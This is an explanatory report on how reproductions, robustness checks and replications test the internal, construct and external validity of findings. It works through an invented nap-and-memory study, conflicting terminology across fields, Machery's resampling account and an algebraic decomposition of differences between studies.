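# Replication and Reproduction in Empirical Research: What Each Shows About Internal and External Validity

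## What replication and reproduction mean, and the kinds of validity they test

Replication and reproduction are ways of checking an empirical finding by doing some or all of the research again. A researcher may rerun the original calculations on the original data, repeat the whole study with new participants, or test the same claim by a different method. Each check can uncover problems that the others miss. Rerunning the calculations may reveal a mistake in the published figures, but it cannot show whether the finding holds for anyone besides the original participants. Scientists agree fairly well about the checks themselves but not about what to call them, and some fields use the two words in opposite senses.

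### An invented study of naps and memory

Suppose a psychologist recruits 400 students at one university and has them all study a list of 40 words after lunch. A computer then randomly assigns 200 of them to nap for an hour in a darkened room and the other 200 to stay awake and read magazines in a room down the corridor. Afterwards, the students stay in the same rooms and write down every word they can remember. The nappers recall 21.5 words on average and the others recall 20. The psychologist concludes that a nap after learning improves memory.

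The study's data are its records of each student's condition, the words each student wrote down, and anything else the psychologist noted, such as hours of sleep the night before. The protocol is the study's procedure, including the treatment (an hour's nap), the measure (the number of words recalled), the instruments (the word list, rooms and answer sheets), and the planned analysis (a comparison of the two averages).

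A difference of 1.5 words is hard to interpret without knowing how much students' scores vary. Researchers therefore often express an effect size in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. If the standard deviation here is 5 words, the effect size is 1.5 / 5 = 0.30 standard deviations, which readers can compare with the result of a study that used a longer list or a different test.

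Another 400 students would have given a somewhat different figure, just by chance. The standard error is the typical size of that chance variation in the estimate. For two groups of 200 it is

5 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.5 words,

or 0.10 standard deviations. Two standard errors on either side of the estimate give a range from 0.10 to 0.50, which is the conventional way of stating how large or small the true effect could be if chance were the only source of error. A larger sample narrows the range: four times as many students would halve the standard error.

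Chance is rarely the only source of error. Suppose that builders were drilling outside the room where the awake students took the test, and that the noise lowered their scores by one word on average. One word is 0.20 standard deviations, so the nap accounts for only 0.10 of the reported 0.30. This is a systematic error, which shifts the results of every run of a protocol in the same direction. If the drilling continued, a run with 40,000 students would still give an estimate close to 0.30, and the standard error would fall to 0.01, making the wrong figure look more certain.

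A study with such an error can be very reliable. Reliability is the extent to which a procedure gives the same result when repeated, and the nap study in the noisy building might give 0.30 every time. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) illustrates this with an archery target on which the arrows cluster tightly in an outer ring. An onlooker who can see the bull's eye knows that the archer's aim is off. Scientists usually cannot see it, so they cannot infer from the tightness of the cluster that it is in the right place. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that automation does not help much, because a laboratory robot can repeat a systematic error with great precision, and a defect in shared software may lead several laboratories to the same false result.

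Whether a result is right, and what it is right about, are questions of validity, and three kinds of validity matter for repeat studies.

Internal validity is the extent to which a study's result is due to the cause being studied and not to a flaw in the study. The drilling lowers the nap study's internal validity because the noise accounts for part of the difference between the groups. A marker who knew which students had napped, and gave them the benefit of the doubt over illegible words, would lower it too. Random assignment guards against flaws in how the groups are formed, such as keener students choosing to nap, but not against anything that happens to the groups afterwards.

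External validity is how far a result holds for people, places, times and materials outside the study. Here the participants were young, came from one university and learned the words after lunch, when many people are sleepy. The effect might be smaller at ten in the morning, or absent among retired people who already sleep in the afternoon.

The psychologist's conclusion was also about "memory", but the students only recalled words from a list about an hour after seeing it. Construct validity is how well a measure or treatment represents what it is meant to represent. Someone interested in memory for lectures or faces may reasonably doubt that recalling a word list represents memory in general. The treatment can be doubted too, because if a third of the nappers lay awake in the dark, the study compared reading with a mixture of sleep and rest.

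### Five ways to repeat it

A repeat study is any study that re-examines an earlier claim, with old or new data. The easiest kind is a reproduction, which runs the same analysis again on the same data and needs no new participants. A colleague asks the psychologist for the data file and the analysis program, then runs the program to check whether it returns 0.30. If it returns 0.20, the published figure probably came from a copying error or another version of the file. If it returns 0.30, the colleague knows that the figure follows from the file and the program, but has not yet learned anything about the drilling.

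The colleague can also use the same file for a robustness check, which is a different defensible analysis addressing the same question. The psychologist may have counted only correctly spelt words. A colleague who accepts misspelt words, or who adjusts for hours of sleep the night before, might find an effect of 0.28 or 0.05. An effect of 0.05 would mean that the conclusion depended heavily on a choice that another competent researcher could have made differently. Both kinds of check use the same 400 students, however, so if chance put more people with good memories into the nap group, every reanalysis starts with that imbalance.

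A replication tests the same claim with data that the original study did not use. In a close replication, often called a direct or exact replication, the new data come from the same kind of population under the same protocol, such as 400 more students at the same university, with the same list in the same hour after lunch. A close replication mainly shows whether the first result was due to sampling error. It can repeat a bias in the original study, so if the team returns to the same rooms while the builders are still there, the two studies will agree on a figure that is wrong by 0.20.

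Another team might keep the claim and change the method. Its students could learn faces or a route through a building, nap at home with a device that records sleep, or take the test together in one quiet hall. This would be a changed-protocol replication, which tests the same claim with new data gathered using a different treatment, measure or instrument. Psychologists usually call this a conceptual replication. A benefit for faces as well as words would be a reason to think the psychologist had found something about memory. A null result would be harder to interpret, because the new face test might be a poor one.

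Finally, a replication in a new setting applies the same protocol to a different population, place or time, for instance to retired people or to nurses coming off a night shift. This is not always clearly distinct from changing the protocol. A team that moved the study to Osaka would need a Japanese word list, and a translated list is a new instrument even if everything else stays the same.

### Which change tests which kind of validity

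Several scholars have tried to classify repeat studies by what they change and what they therefore test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* describes a scheme by Omar Gómez, Natalia Juristo and Sira Vegas (2010), who counted 79 types of replication in the earlier literature and reduced them to a handful of purposes. In their scheme, a repeat study that changes nothing tests for sampling error. One that uses a different site, experimenters or apparatus tests internal validity, because an effect that still appears was probably not a product of one laboratory. Changing how the thing under study is measured or produced tests construct validity, and changing the population tests external validity.

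This fits the nap study well. Moving the experiment to a quiet building would reveal the effect of the drilling, and switching from words to faces would test what the psychologist means by memory. However, the encyclopedia also describes an earlier scheme by the psychologist Stefan Schmidt (2009), which treats a new outcome measure as a way to detect artefacts, and so as a test of internal validity. Gómez, Juristo and Vegas would say it tests construct validity. Each seems right for some measures. Replacing a biased human marker with a computer removes a suspected flaw without changing what the test measures, whereas replacing words with faces does change it. A researcher therefore has to know what a change removes or varies before saying which kind of validity it tests.

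Schmidt adds a purpose that the other scheme lacks, control for fraud. The same changes that control for artefacts also control for fraud. Both schemes also include the caveat that nobody can hold everything else constant. If a team moves the nap study to a quiet building in another city, it will have different students as well as less noise, and either could explain a smaller effect.

### How the words came to conflict

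The computational meaning of "reproducible" comes from a group of geophysicists at Stanford who made images of the earth's interior from recordings of seismic waves. In *Electronic Documents Give Reproducible Research a New Meaning*, Claerbout and Karrenbach (1992) described research reports on CD-ROM with a button in each reproducible figure's caption that rebuilt the figure from its data, parameters and programs. To check a whole report, someone deleted the reproducible figures with one command, rebuilt them with another and checked whether the originals had come back. They wrote that judging reproducibility no longer took an expert and that "a clerk can do it". A clerk could do it because the check involved no judgement about whether an image resembled the rock underground. In the group's latest progress report at the time, somewhat more than half of the 246 illustrations were reproducible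 in this sense.

*Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) traces how this usage spread. The statistician David Donoho adopted it at Stanford in the 1990s. In 2006 the biostatistician Roger Peng and colleagues, who worked on epidemiology, paired it with the term "replication", which they used when independent investigators confirm a finding with their own data. They proposed reproducibility as a minimum standard for studies that are too expensive to repeat or that depended on an event that won't recur, such as an outbreak.

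Other fields used these terms differently. In an influential 1995 political science article on the "replication standard," Gary King asked authors to supply enough information for a third party to obtain their results again, which is close to what the Stanford group meant by reproducibility. Barba counted 96 uses of "replication" in the article and two of "reproduce" as a verb.

In chemistry and in metrology, the science of measurement, "reproducibility" had long involved new measurements. Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, quotes a standard textbook of analytical chemistry. One student performs five titrations (measurements of the concentration of a solution) in quick succession with the same glassware, and the spread of the five results shows the repeatability of the method. If different people in different laboratories perform the five titrations, the spread shows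 its reproducibility. The textbook connects the two with an equation:

s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

Here s_r is the standard deviation of results within one laboratory, s_L² is the variance due to differences between laboratories, and s_R is the standard deviation across all of them. If s_r is 3 units and s_L is 4, then s_R is 5. A systematic error in one laboratory, such as a badly calibrated balance, shifts all of that laboratory's results together, so it adds nothing to s_r and shows up only in s_L, which can't be estimated without results from other laboratories. An error in the method itself, which every laboratory shares, appears in neither term.

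Computer scientists thus had two traditions to choose from. Drummond (2009), in *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, a paper for a machine learning workshop, used "replicability" for an exact rerun and "reproducibility" for experiments that deliberately change something, which Drummond considered more valuable. Barba regards this as an arbitrary swap of terms that already had settled meanings. Plesser agrees with Drummond's choice of words, arguing that it brings computing into line with the experimental sciences. Barba's own catalogue gives Plesser some support, since it places a 1991 article by the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, published a year before Claerbout and Karrenbach's paper, in the same camp as Drummond.

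The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, then adopted both usages in turn. In 2016 it introduced badges for articles whose results another team had confirmed. Citing the vocabulary of metrology, it used "replicability" for a different team's success with the same experimental setup, and "reproducibility" for success with a different setup. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that, after the society consulted the National Information Standards Organization, a US standards body, its publications board voted to swap the two definitions to match the wider scientific community. The notice describes the change as relatively minor. However, a "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 and a "Results Reproduced" badge from 2021 both certify that another group obtained the result with the authors' own programs and materials. Badges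 issued since the change carry the version number 1.1, and readers need it to know which definition applies.

Meanwhile, a National Academies committee set out four questions about a result: are the data and analysis open enough for someone to check, do they support the result, can someone find it again in the same study context, and can someone find it in a broader set of contexts? The committee separated reproducibility from replicability at the line between the second and third questions. Reproducibility means obtaining consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability means obtaining consistent results across studies that each collected their own data. The committee called a result "generalizable" if it also holds in other contexts or populations.

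The ACM and the National Academies now agree on what to call most computational work, but they still disagree about experiments like the nap study. The ACM distinguishes reproduction from replication by whether the setup is the same, while the National Academies distinguish them by whether the data are new. If a second team follows the nap protocol exactly with 400 new students, it has the same setup but new data. Its work is a reproduction in the ACM's current terms and a replication in the National Academies' terms.

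The US government used the terms the opposite way in 2025. In guidance to all federal agencies on 23 June, the White House science office, OSTP (2025), defined replicability as performing the same study with the same methods and conditions and getting the same result. It defined reproducibility as the ability of independent researchers to test a hypothesis "through multiple methods" and get consistent results. NIH (2025), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, copied the reproducibility definition into its own plan in August. The U.S. Treasury's *Tenets of Gold Standard Science* defines replicability as something closer to a rerun, in which the same researchers and outside reviewers can perform the same analysis and get the same results. In *A Response to OSTP Agency Guidance for Implementing Gold Standard Science*, Lupia, Goodman and colleagues (2025) recommended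 the National Academies' 2019 report to the agencies as one model for coordination, but did not mention that the report's definitions contradict the guidance.

The most careful recent attempt at a common vocabulary is *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (3 December 2025), a glossary from the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that has run several large replication projects. It uses "reproducibility" for checks that repeat the same analysis on the same data, "robustness" for checks that apply justifiable alternative analyses to the same data, and "replicability" for checks that use independent data. The Center admits that it had used the terms inconsistently, since its well-known "Reproducibility Projects" collected new data and so tested replicability. It drew up the definitions for SCORE, a programme of repeat studies in the social and behavioural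 sciences whose main papers appeared in 2026 under the same three headings. Unfortunately, the glossary makes "repeatability" the umbrella term for all three checks, while in metrology the word has the narrowest meaning, repeated measurement by the same operator with the same equipment within a short time.

Researchers still define the two terms differently despite the glossary. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) use "replicability" when the data, code and model are the same, and "reproducibility" when the same model is applied to new data. They note in a footnote that some disciplines reverse these terms. *The Replication Assessment Problem in Software Engineering* (2026) follows the ACM's current scheme, which defines a reproduction as a study carried out by a different team with an identical setup.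 In data visualisation research, *Beyond Advocacy* (2026) still finds the naming conventions of different communities incompatible and ambiguous.

### Translating between authors

The table gives each source's word for three situations.

| Source | Same data, same analysis | New data, same protocol | New data, changed protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claerbout and Karrenbach | reproducibility | no term | no term |
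| Metrology, as quoted by Plesser | no term | repeatability in one laboratory, reproducibility across several | reproducibility, if the instrument changes |
| Drummond | replicability | replicability, if nothing at all changes | reproducibility |
| ACM, 2016 to May 2020 | replicability | replicability | reproducibility |
| National Academies | reproducibility | replicability | replicability |
| ACM, since May 2020 | reproducibility | reproducibility | replicability |
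| OSTP | replicability | replicability | reproducibility |
| Center for Open Science | reproducibility | replicability | replicability |
| Timoneda and Vallejo Vera | replicability | reproducibility | no separate term |

The rows for Drummond, the early ACM badges and OSTP are the most likely to mislead. In these rows, "replication" means an exact repeat and "reproduction" means a test under a different protocol. A reader who learned the terms from the 2025 glossary will instead expect reproduction to be a narrow check on old data and replication to be a test that needs new data. If told that a team had "reproduced" the nap effect, that reader would think someone had rerun a program, when the team might have tested face memory in another country.

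The terms in all the rows are also ambiguous between repeating a study and getting the same result. Stahel (2025) observes in *Replicability* that "not replicable" ought to mean that nobody can carry out the study again, because the documentation is too thin or because the event, like the Big Bang, happened once. In practice it usually means that somebody repeated the study and got a different result. FORRT's *Understanding Reproductions and Replications*, a handbook chapter for people who conduct repeat studies, separates the attempt from the outcome and says that a study "was replicated" whenever someone has tried to repeat it, whatever the result.

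Readers can work out what an author means, whichever word the author uses, by asking whether the data are new and whether the protocol has changed. A study that uses the original data and an unchanged protocol is a reproduction. If it uses the original data but changes the analysis, it is a robustness check. A study that uses new data and an unchanged protocol is a close replication, or a replication in a new setting if the participants, place or time differ in kind from the original. If the data are new and the treatment, measure or instrument has changed, the study is a changed-protocol replication. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's "replicability" involves neither new data nor a changed protocol, so it refers to reproduction.

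The rest of this report uses these definitions, which follow the 2025 glossary but divide its "replication" more finely. "Replication" and "reproduction" refer to the attempt, so the outcome needs separate terms. A colleague who writes a new program for the psychologist's planned analysis and runs it on the original data is doing a reproduction, because the analysis is the same even though the code is different. The ACM would call this a replication. Records that the psychologist collected but left out of the original study count as new data, so testing the claim on them is a replication, even if all the students signed up in the same week.

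## Stating the claim and choosing what the repeat keeps and changes

Anyone planning a repeat study has to decide what the original study claimed, because the claim determines what the repeat must keep. The psychologist in the nap study concluded that a nap after learning improves memory. The data directly support a much narrower claim, that students at one university who napped for an hour after lunch recalled more words from one list than students who read magazines. A repeat with a different word list can test the broad claim but not the narrow one, which is about the original list.

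### The parts of a study

A common way of dividing up a study comes from the educational psychologist Lee Cronbach. He and Shapiro distinguished four components in 1982, as *What is a replication*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains. The units are the members of the population from which the researchers draw their sample. The treatments are the independent variables, such as the conditions that an experiment compares. The outcomes are the dependent variables, which the researchers measure. The setting is everything else that could affect the outcomes or their relation to the treatments. Which parts of the setting matter depends on the field. Room temperature is irrelevant to many psychology experiments, but changing the temperature in a chemistry experiment may make it a different experiment.

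Each component can also be fixed or random. A component is random if the researchers treat what they used as a sample from a wider set, whether or not they selected it randomly. It is fixed if they chose it deliberately and claim nothing beyond it. The psychologist was not interested in those 400 students in particular, so the students are a random component. Other components are harder to classify, and the table shows only one reasonable way to do it.

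| Component | What the psychologist used | Marking |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 400 students | sample of the university's students |
| Treatment | an hour's nap in a darkened room | fixed |
| Treatment (comparison) | an hour of reading magazines | fixed |
| Outcome (material) | one list of 40 words | sample of common words |
| Outcome (test) | written recall about an hour after study | fixed |
| Setting (place) | two rooms on one corridor | sample of quiet rooms |
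| Setting (time) | after lunch | fixed |
| Setting (staff) | the psychologist's own team | sample of competent teams |

Planners of a repeat study easily overlook who will run it. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal warned in 1990 that researchers who share a theory or training tend to get similar results, so a repeat run by the original researcher's former students would poorly represent competent teams in general.

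These markings fit a claim about hour-long naps, the early afternoon and word recall. For a claim about "memory", the nap length, the test and the time of day would have to be samples too, and the study contains only one of each. Yarkoni argues in *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)* that psychologists routinely make verbal claims far wider than their statistical models support. In the nap study, the standard error of 0.10 reflects only variation among students. If the 40 words favored people who had just slept, perhaps because the words were unusually easy to picture, testing another 40,000 students on the same list would not reveal it.

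### Machery's Resampling Account

In *What Is a Replication?*, the philosopher Edouard Machery (2020) defines replication using the distinction between fixed and random components. By his definition, a replication draws new samples, from the same populations, for the components that the original researchers treated as random, and leaves every fixed component unchanged. Its purpose is to test reliability by showing whether the original result was a fluke of sampling. A study that changes a fixed component or samples from a different population is a different experiment, which Machery calls an extension. He regards an extension as a test of the original's validity or of the range of conditions in which the phenomenon occurs.

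Under the markings above, a study with 400 new students from the university is a replication. It is still a replication if it also uses a new list of 40 common words, because the words are a sample. Changing the nap to 20 minutes or recruiting retired people makes the study an extension. The new word list would also make it an extension if the psychologist had marked the list as fixed. The markings therefore have to be made before a study can be labeled a replication or an extension, but published papers seldom include them.

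Machery's example of sampled treatments is a 1995 experiment by Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, who wrote 15 probability problems, put each into four formats, and tested 60 people. People did much better with frequencies, such as 10 in every 1,000, than with probabilities or percentages. The 15 problems were a sample of all problems of that kind, so a repeat with 15 new ones would count as a replication. Psychologists would usually call a repeat with new participants a direct replication and a repeat with new problems a conceptual one, but Machery sees both as drawing another sample. Machery therefore considers the notion of conceptual replication confused, and thinks the dispute over whether direct or conceptual replications are worth more should disappear.

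Halina (2021), in *Replications in Comparative Psychology*, applied the account to experiments on whether nonhuman primates understand what others perceive or know, and found that genuine replications are common in that field.

If a replication tests only reliability, its failure shows little about whether the claim is true. In the lecture *What is a Replication?*, Fitelson (2026) distinguishes undercutting a piece of evidence from rebutting a claim. If repeats of the nap study tend to find no benefit, they undercut the original, which no longer gives a good reason to believe that naps help. They generally do not rebut the claim, because an unreliable experiment is compatible with naps helping or not helping. This seems right for small repeats, but a close replication with 40,000 students and an estimate near zero would also be direct evidence against any sizeable benefit under that protocol.

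### Objections to the account

Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021) argue in *Discussion*, a reply to Machery, that the account differs little from existing functional accounts, which classify replications by their purpose, as Schmidt's scheme does. They also find it too restrictive about what researchers may generalize from a replication, and attribute this to a misunderstanding of how random sampling relates to generalizing. In the nap study, for example, the psychologist recruited volunteers instead of drawing names from the student register. People still expect the result to apply to other students at the university, because they know of no reason why volunteers' memories should respond differently to sleep. That expectation rests on knowledge about sleep and memory, which might also support a conclusion about students elsewhere, whom nobody sampled.

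Their remaining objection is that the dispute over direct and conceptual replication was partly about values and how to allocate research resources, which a new definition does not settle. A laboratory that can afford one more study still has to choose between testing 400 more students on words and testing 400 on faces.

Other critics doubt that anyone can specify populations exactly enough. A university's student body changes each year, so strictly speaking, students recruited next autumn come from a different population, and every repeat would be an extension. Machery wants researchers to state their populations more precisely. That would help, but scientists replicated experiments long before anyone stated populations that precisely.

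It is also hard to maintain that replications test only reliability. In the table, the two rooms are a sample of quiet rooms. A second team that resamples them will probably use a building with no drilling outside, and its estimate may fall from 0.30 to about 0.10. The fall would show that the result was unreliable across rooms, as Machery could say, but it would be equally good evidence that noise produced much of the original effect, which is a matter of internal validity. Similarly, resampling the words can expose a construct validity problem if the effect depended on a peculiarity of the first list.

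In *Against the Resampling Account of Replication*, Matarese (2022) argues that the distinction between direct and conceptual replication is meaningful and calls Machery's proposal to abolish it a misleading "semantic shift". Matarese concedes that some interpretations of conceptual replication are misconceived, but offers another in which direct and conceptual replication have different functions. A defender of Machery has replied that conceptual replication in Matarese's sense is conceptually impossible, and that Machery was therefore right to abolish the distinction.

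In one experiment on expectation effects, experimenters who believed that some rats were "maze bright" recorded faster times for them, although the rats did not differ. Another tests whether experimenters record faster heartbeats for volunteers who they wrongly believe have drunk caffeine. Machery's critics want to call the caffeine experiment a conceptual replication because it tests for the same phenomenon. On Machery's account it is an extension because both the treatment and the measure have changed. Both sides can agree about what the caffeine result would show, so much of their disagreement seems to be about words. The practical advantage of Machery's account is that researchers must say which components they regard as samples.

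### A definition based on what each outcome would mean

Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, start from the claim instead of the sampling. They argue that the usual definition of replication, repeating a procedure to see whether the finding recurs, is intuitive but wrong. Taken literally, it might require a team repeating an American study in the Philippines to give Tagalog speakers the materials in English. It would also make replication impossible in much observational research, since nobody can recreate a supernova or an election.

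Nosek and Errington define a replication as a study whose every possible outcome would be evidence about an earlier claim. A consistent result has to increase confidence in the claim and an inconsistent result has to reduce it, though not necessarily by the same amount. A study that meets only the first condition is a generalizability test, and they think many "conceptual replications" are of this type. Before collecting data, a researcher can check whether a planned study is a replication by asking, "If this fails, will I be less confident in the original claim?"

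Suppose a team tests the nap effect on retired people. The study is a replication if the team holds that naps help adults of any age and would give up that view after a null result. With the same participants and procedure, it is a generalizability test if the team would instead respond to a null result by saying that older people sleep differently. Machery would call the study an extension in either case, as long as the original sampled only students.

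Without a good theory, it makes sense to stay close to the original procedure. If little is known about whether the nap effect depends on the time of day, a failure to find it at ten in the morning would be weak evidence against a finding made after lunch. Copying the procedure makes a failure harder to explain away. As the theory improves, researchers can say in advance which changes should make no difference, so more varied studies qualify as replications. *The role of replication studies in theory building* argues that good replications require a great deal of prior theory and that even good conceptual replications contribute little to theory in return.

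Whether a study counts as a replication can also change after it is done. Otto Loewi showed that the vagus nerve of a frog releases a substance, now known as acetylcholine, that slows the heart. Loewi and others later failed to repeat the result. The original experiment had used winter frogs, while the failed attempts used summer frogs, whose hearts respond much less to acetylcholine. Physiologists had thought of the summer experiments as replications, but once they understood the seasonal difference, they no longer counted them as tests of the same claim.

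Loewi's defenders were right about the frogs, but a researcher defending a false claim can make the same kind of excuse. Nosek and Errington acknowledge that people may dismiss an unwelcome failure as "not really a replication" after seeing the result, and that it can be hard to tell honest reasons from motivated ones. They advise committing to an interpretation beforehand and replicating again if doubts remain. The excuse can also be tested. For example, someone who blames the season can run the experiment in both seasons.

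### Which president should the repeat use?

The wording of a claim affects what a repeat should keep and what it can change. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), which reports the SCORE programme's attempts to replicate 274 published claims, gives the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A repeat today could use Obama, the current US president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which features of the stimulus matter to the claim.

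To make this concrete, suppose the 2009 researchers described a farm subsidy to a group of Democrats and told half of them that President Obama supported it. Those participants liked the subsidy more. At least four claims fit this result:

- Voters move towards policies that a sitting president of their own party supports. A repeat should use the current president and recruit from that president's party. Using Obama would remove an essential feature, since Obama no longer holds office.
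- Obama in particular could persuade Democrats. The repeat has to use Obama, although a former president whom the youngest participants barely remember is a somewhat different stimulus, even with identical wording.
- People follow their national leader. A Canadian repeat should then use the Canadian prime minister.
- Democrats responded to Obama in this way in 2009. No new experiment can test this, though unused survey records from that year might.

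Machery's account leads to the same choice. If Obama is a fixed component, a replication must keep Obama. If Obama stands for presidents, leaders or popular politicians, a replication can use another member of the set, but the researchers have to say which set they mean. The original study sampled only one member, so it gives weak support for a claim about the whole set.

A team with enough participants can test more than one reading of the claim. It could randomly assign people to hear that Obama supports the subsidy, that the current president supports it, or to hear about it with no supporter named. If only the current president's support changes opinions, holding office probably matters. If only Obama's does, the effect is more likely to be personal. All the groups come from the same population in the same month, so differences between them cannot be due to changes in the electorate since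 2009.

The SCORE teams planned their studies as good-faith tests of the original claims and had the plans reviewed in advance. Even so, the paper describes calling a study a replication as a theoretical commitment that can be mistaken. When results differ, the debate commonly turns to whether the new study was a replication at all, which the paper calls reasonable.

### What cancels in the difference between two studies

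A little algebra helps to show what a disagreement can reveal. Slough and Tyson (2025), in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, write the result of a study, in slightly simplified notation, as

e = τ(m, c, θ) + ε

Here m is how the researchers measure the outcome, c is the contrast (the two conditions they compare), and θ is the setting, including the participants. Together these determine the target, τ, which is the effect the researchers aim to estimate. The last term, ε, is random noise. Slough and Tyson call a difference between targets a target discrepancy when the same design has different effects in different settings, and an artifactual discrepancy when the designs themselves differ.

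For planning a repeat, it is convenient to split the target into three parts:

estimate = true effect + bias of the protocol + departure due to the setting + sampling error

or e = T + b + d + ε. The true effect, T, is the average effect over all the people and conditions that the claim covers. The bias, b, is whatever the protocol adds or subtracts, through an outright flaw such as the drilling or through a poor match between word recall and memory. The departure, d, is how far the effect among these participants, at this place and time, differs from the average.

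Suppose the claim is about adults in general and the true effect of a nap is 0.06 standard deviations. The drilling adds 0.20. Students after lunch benefit by 0.04 more than the average adult, and the sampling error happens to be zero. The estimate is then

0.06 + 0.20 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.30.

Subtracting the estimate of a second study of the same claim from that of the first gives

e₁ − e₂ = (b₁ − b₂) + (d₁ − d₂) + (ε₁ − ε₂).

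The true effect cancels out when one estimate is subtracted from the other, so two studies can both report 0.30 when the true effect is 0.06. Whether the other terms also cancel depends on what the second team changed.

| Kind of repeat | What cancels, besides the true effect | What can explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | everything | a mistake in the data file, the program or the published figure |
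| Robustness check | the setting, most of the sampling error, and all bias except that of the analysis | the choice of analysis |
| Close replication | bias and setting, nearly | sampling error |
| Changed-protocol replication, same population and place | setting | bias, sampling error |
| Replication in a new setting, same protocol | bias | setting, sampling error |
| New protocol in a new setting | nothing | bias, setting, sampling error |

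Some sampling error can remain in a robustness check, because a different analysis may drop some of the students or weight them differently. For a close replication, the word "nearly" is there because no two samples or days are quite alike.

Sampling error remains in every kind of replication. Each nap study with 400 students has a standard error of 0.10, so the standard error of the difference between two of them is √(0.10² + 0.10²), or 0.14. Differences of up to about 0.28 are therefore unsurprising even if nothing else has changed. Moving the study to quiet rooms at the same university should reduce the estimate by 0.20, but chance could easily hide or mimic that reduction. Enlarging only the repeat could not bring the standard error of the difference below the original's 0.10. The team would do better to run noisy and quiet versions side by side. With 1,600 students in each version, the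 standard error of the difference would be 0.07, small enough for a difference of 0.20 to stand out.

Repeats are hardest to interpret when they change the protocol and the setting together. Suppose, ignoring sampling error, that a team studies retired people in a quiet building with no drilling. These participants benefit by 0.06 less than the average adult, so the estimate is 0.06 + 0 − 0.06 = 0. The difference from the original is 0.30, of which 0.20 is due to the noise and 0.10 to the participants. But the team sees only the total, so it could attribute all of it to the drilling or all of it to the participants' age, and either explanation would fit the result.

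Agreement can also mislead. If nurses coming off a night shift benefit by 0.24 more than the average adult, a study of them in a quiet hospital will give 0.06 + 0 + 0.24 = 0.30, exactly the original result. A reader might wrongly conclude that the original protocol was sound and that the effect is the same in both groups.

A third study can separate the two explanations. If the team tests retired people in the original noisy rooms, it will get 0.06 + 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.20. This is 0.10 below the original result because the participants differ, and 0.20 above the quiet study of retired people because of the noise. The calculation assumes that the effects of bias and setting add together. If retired people hear less well and the drilling bothers them less, the noise will affect them differently from students, and the team will have measured its effect only on retired people.

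For a similar reason, a difference between two studies' results can provide information about external validity only if the studies are "harmonized", meaning that they make the same comparison and measure the outcome in the same way. Slough and Tyson show this and reject the common view that replication in general provides such information. A team in Osaka might copy the nap exactly but make one small change, having the other group rest quietly instead of reading magazines. If rest also helps memory, the estimate will be smaller in Osaka even if Japanese and American students respond to naps identically.

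They apply this to the direction of an effect as well as its size. A mechanism has exact external validity if the same design would have the same effect everywhere, and sign-congruent external validity if the effect would always have the same sign. The weaker condition suits claims such as "naps improve memory", which do not say by how much. But comparing signs still requires harmonized designs, even with more studies. Adding studies averages out random error but can magnify the influence of differences in design.

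Researchers can sometimes estimate part of the setting term. *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications* (Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler, 2023) presents a way to calculate how much of the difference between an original study's results and its replication's results comes from differences in participants' recorded characteristics. If both nap teams recorded age and usual hours of sleep, this method could show how much of the difference in their results those two variables explain. It can't account for characteristics that neither team recorded, such as whether participants were used to napping.

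### Does reproduction check internal validity, and replication external validity?

The four-term model supports only part of the claim, sometimes used to summarise the subject, that reproduction checks internal validity and replication checks external validity. FORRT's *Understanding Replications and Reproductions* comes close to making this claim in a table that describes a finding that reproduces but does not replicate as "reproducible but not generalizable".

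A reproduction does not check internal validity in the usual sense, since rerunning the program cannot reveal the drilling. Robustness checks help somewhat more. If the nappers had also slept longer the night before, and the psychologist had recorded this, adjusting for it could remove one rival explanation.

The half about replication is true of a replication in a new setting, as long as the protocol stays the same. It is mostly wrong about close replication, where a failure may mean only that the first estimate was a fluke. Calling the finding "not generalizable" would then be wrong, since there was no effect to generalize. FORRT's *Planning and Conducting Reproductions and Replications* gives a better description. It lists detecting false positives among the purposes of a close replication, along with checking external validity for variables that the theory treats as irrelevant. A close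 replication is only a weak check on external validity, because it varies so little.

Changed-protocol replications fit the slogan worst, because some test internal validity and others test construct validity, which the slogan omits. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel argue that the emphasis on internal validity in quantitative research has allowed researchers to neglect both construct and external validity. Construct and external validity are easy to confuse. Fitelson treats a repeat that uses a different measure of depression as a test of external validity, but if the patients and clinic are the same, a different result is more informative about the measures than about where the treatment works.

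The flaw may also be in the repeat, though the slogan suggests that a repeat tests only the original. FORRT's *Discussion* notes that a discrepancy may come from weaknesses in either study's statistics or in its internal, construct or external validity. Suppose the psychologist's building had been quiet, giving an estimate of 0.10, and the second team's nappers had taken their test beside a building site, where the noise lowered the estimate to −0.10. The studies would again differ by 0.20, and someone would have to check the conditions in both buildings to find out which result the noise had distorted.

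## Rechecking the same data: rerunning the analysis and trying other analyses

Repeat studies that use existing data take the least work, so FORRT recommends a reproduction before any replication. If the psychologist's 0.30 were a misprint for 0.03, a colleague could find out in an afternoon, without recruiting another 400 students. Robustness checks take somewhat more work because someone has to devise and run the alternative analyses.

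### Carrying out a reproduction

Rechecking begins with getting the data and the code. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), the SCORE teams looked in the article and its supplements, searched repositories and the authors' websites, and then emailed the corresponding author. A colleague should ask for the raw records as well as the file that the original researchers analysed, because that file would already contain any mistakes made in preparing it. In the nap study, someone had to score 400 answer sheets, decide what to do with blank ones and match each sheet to a condition.

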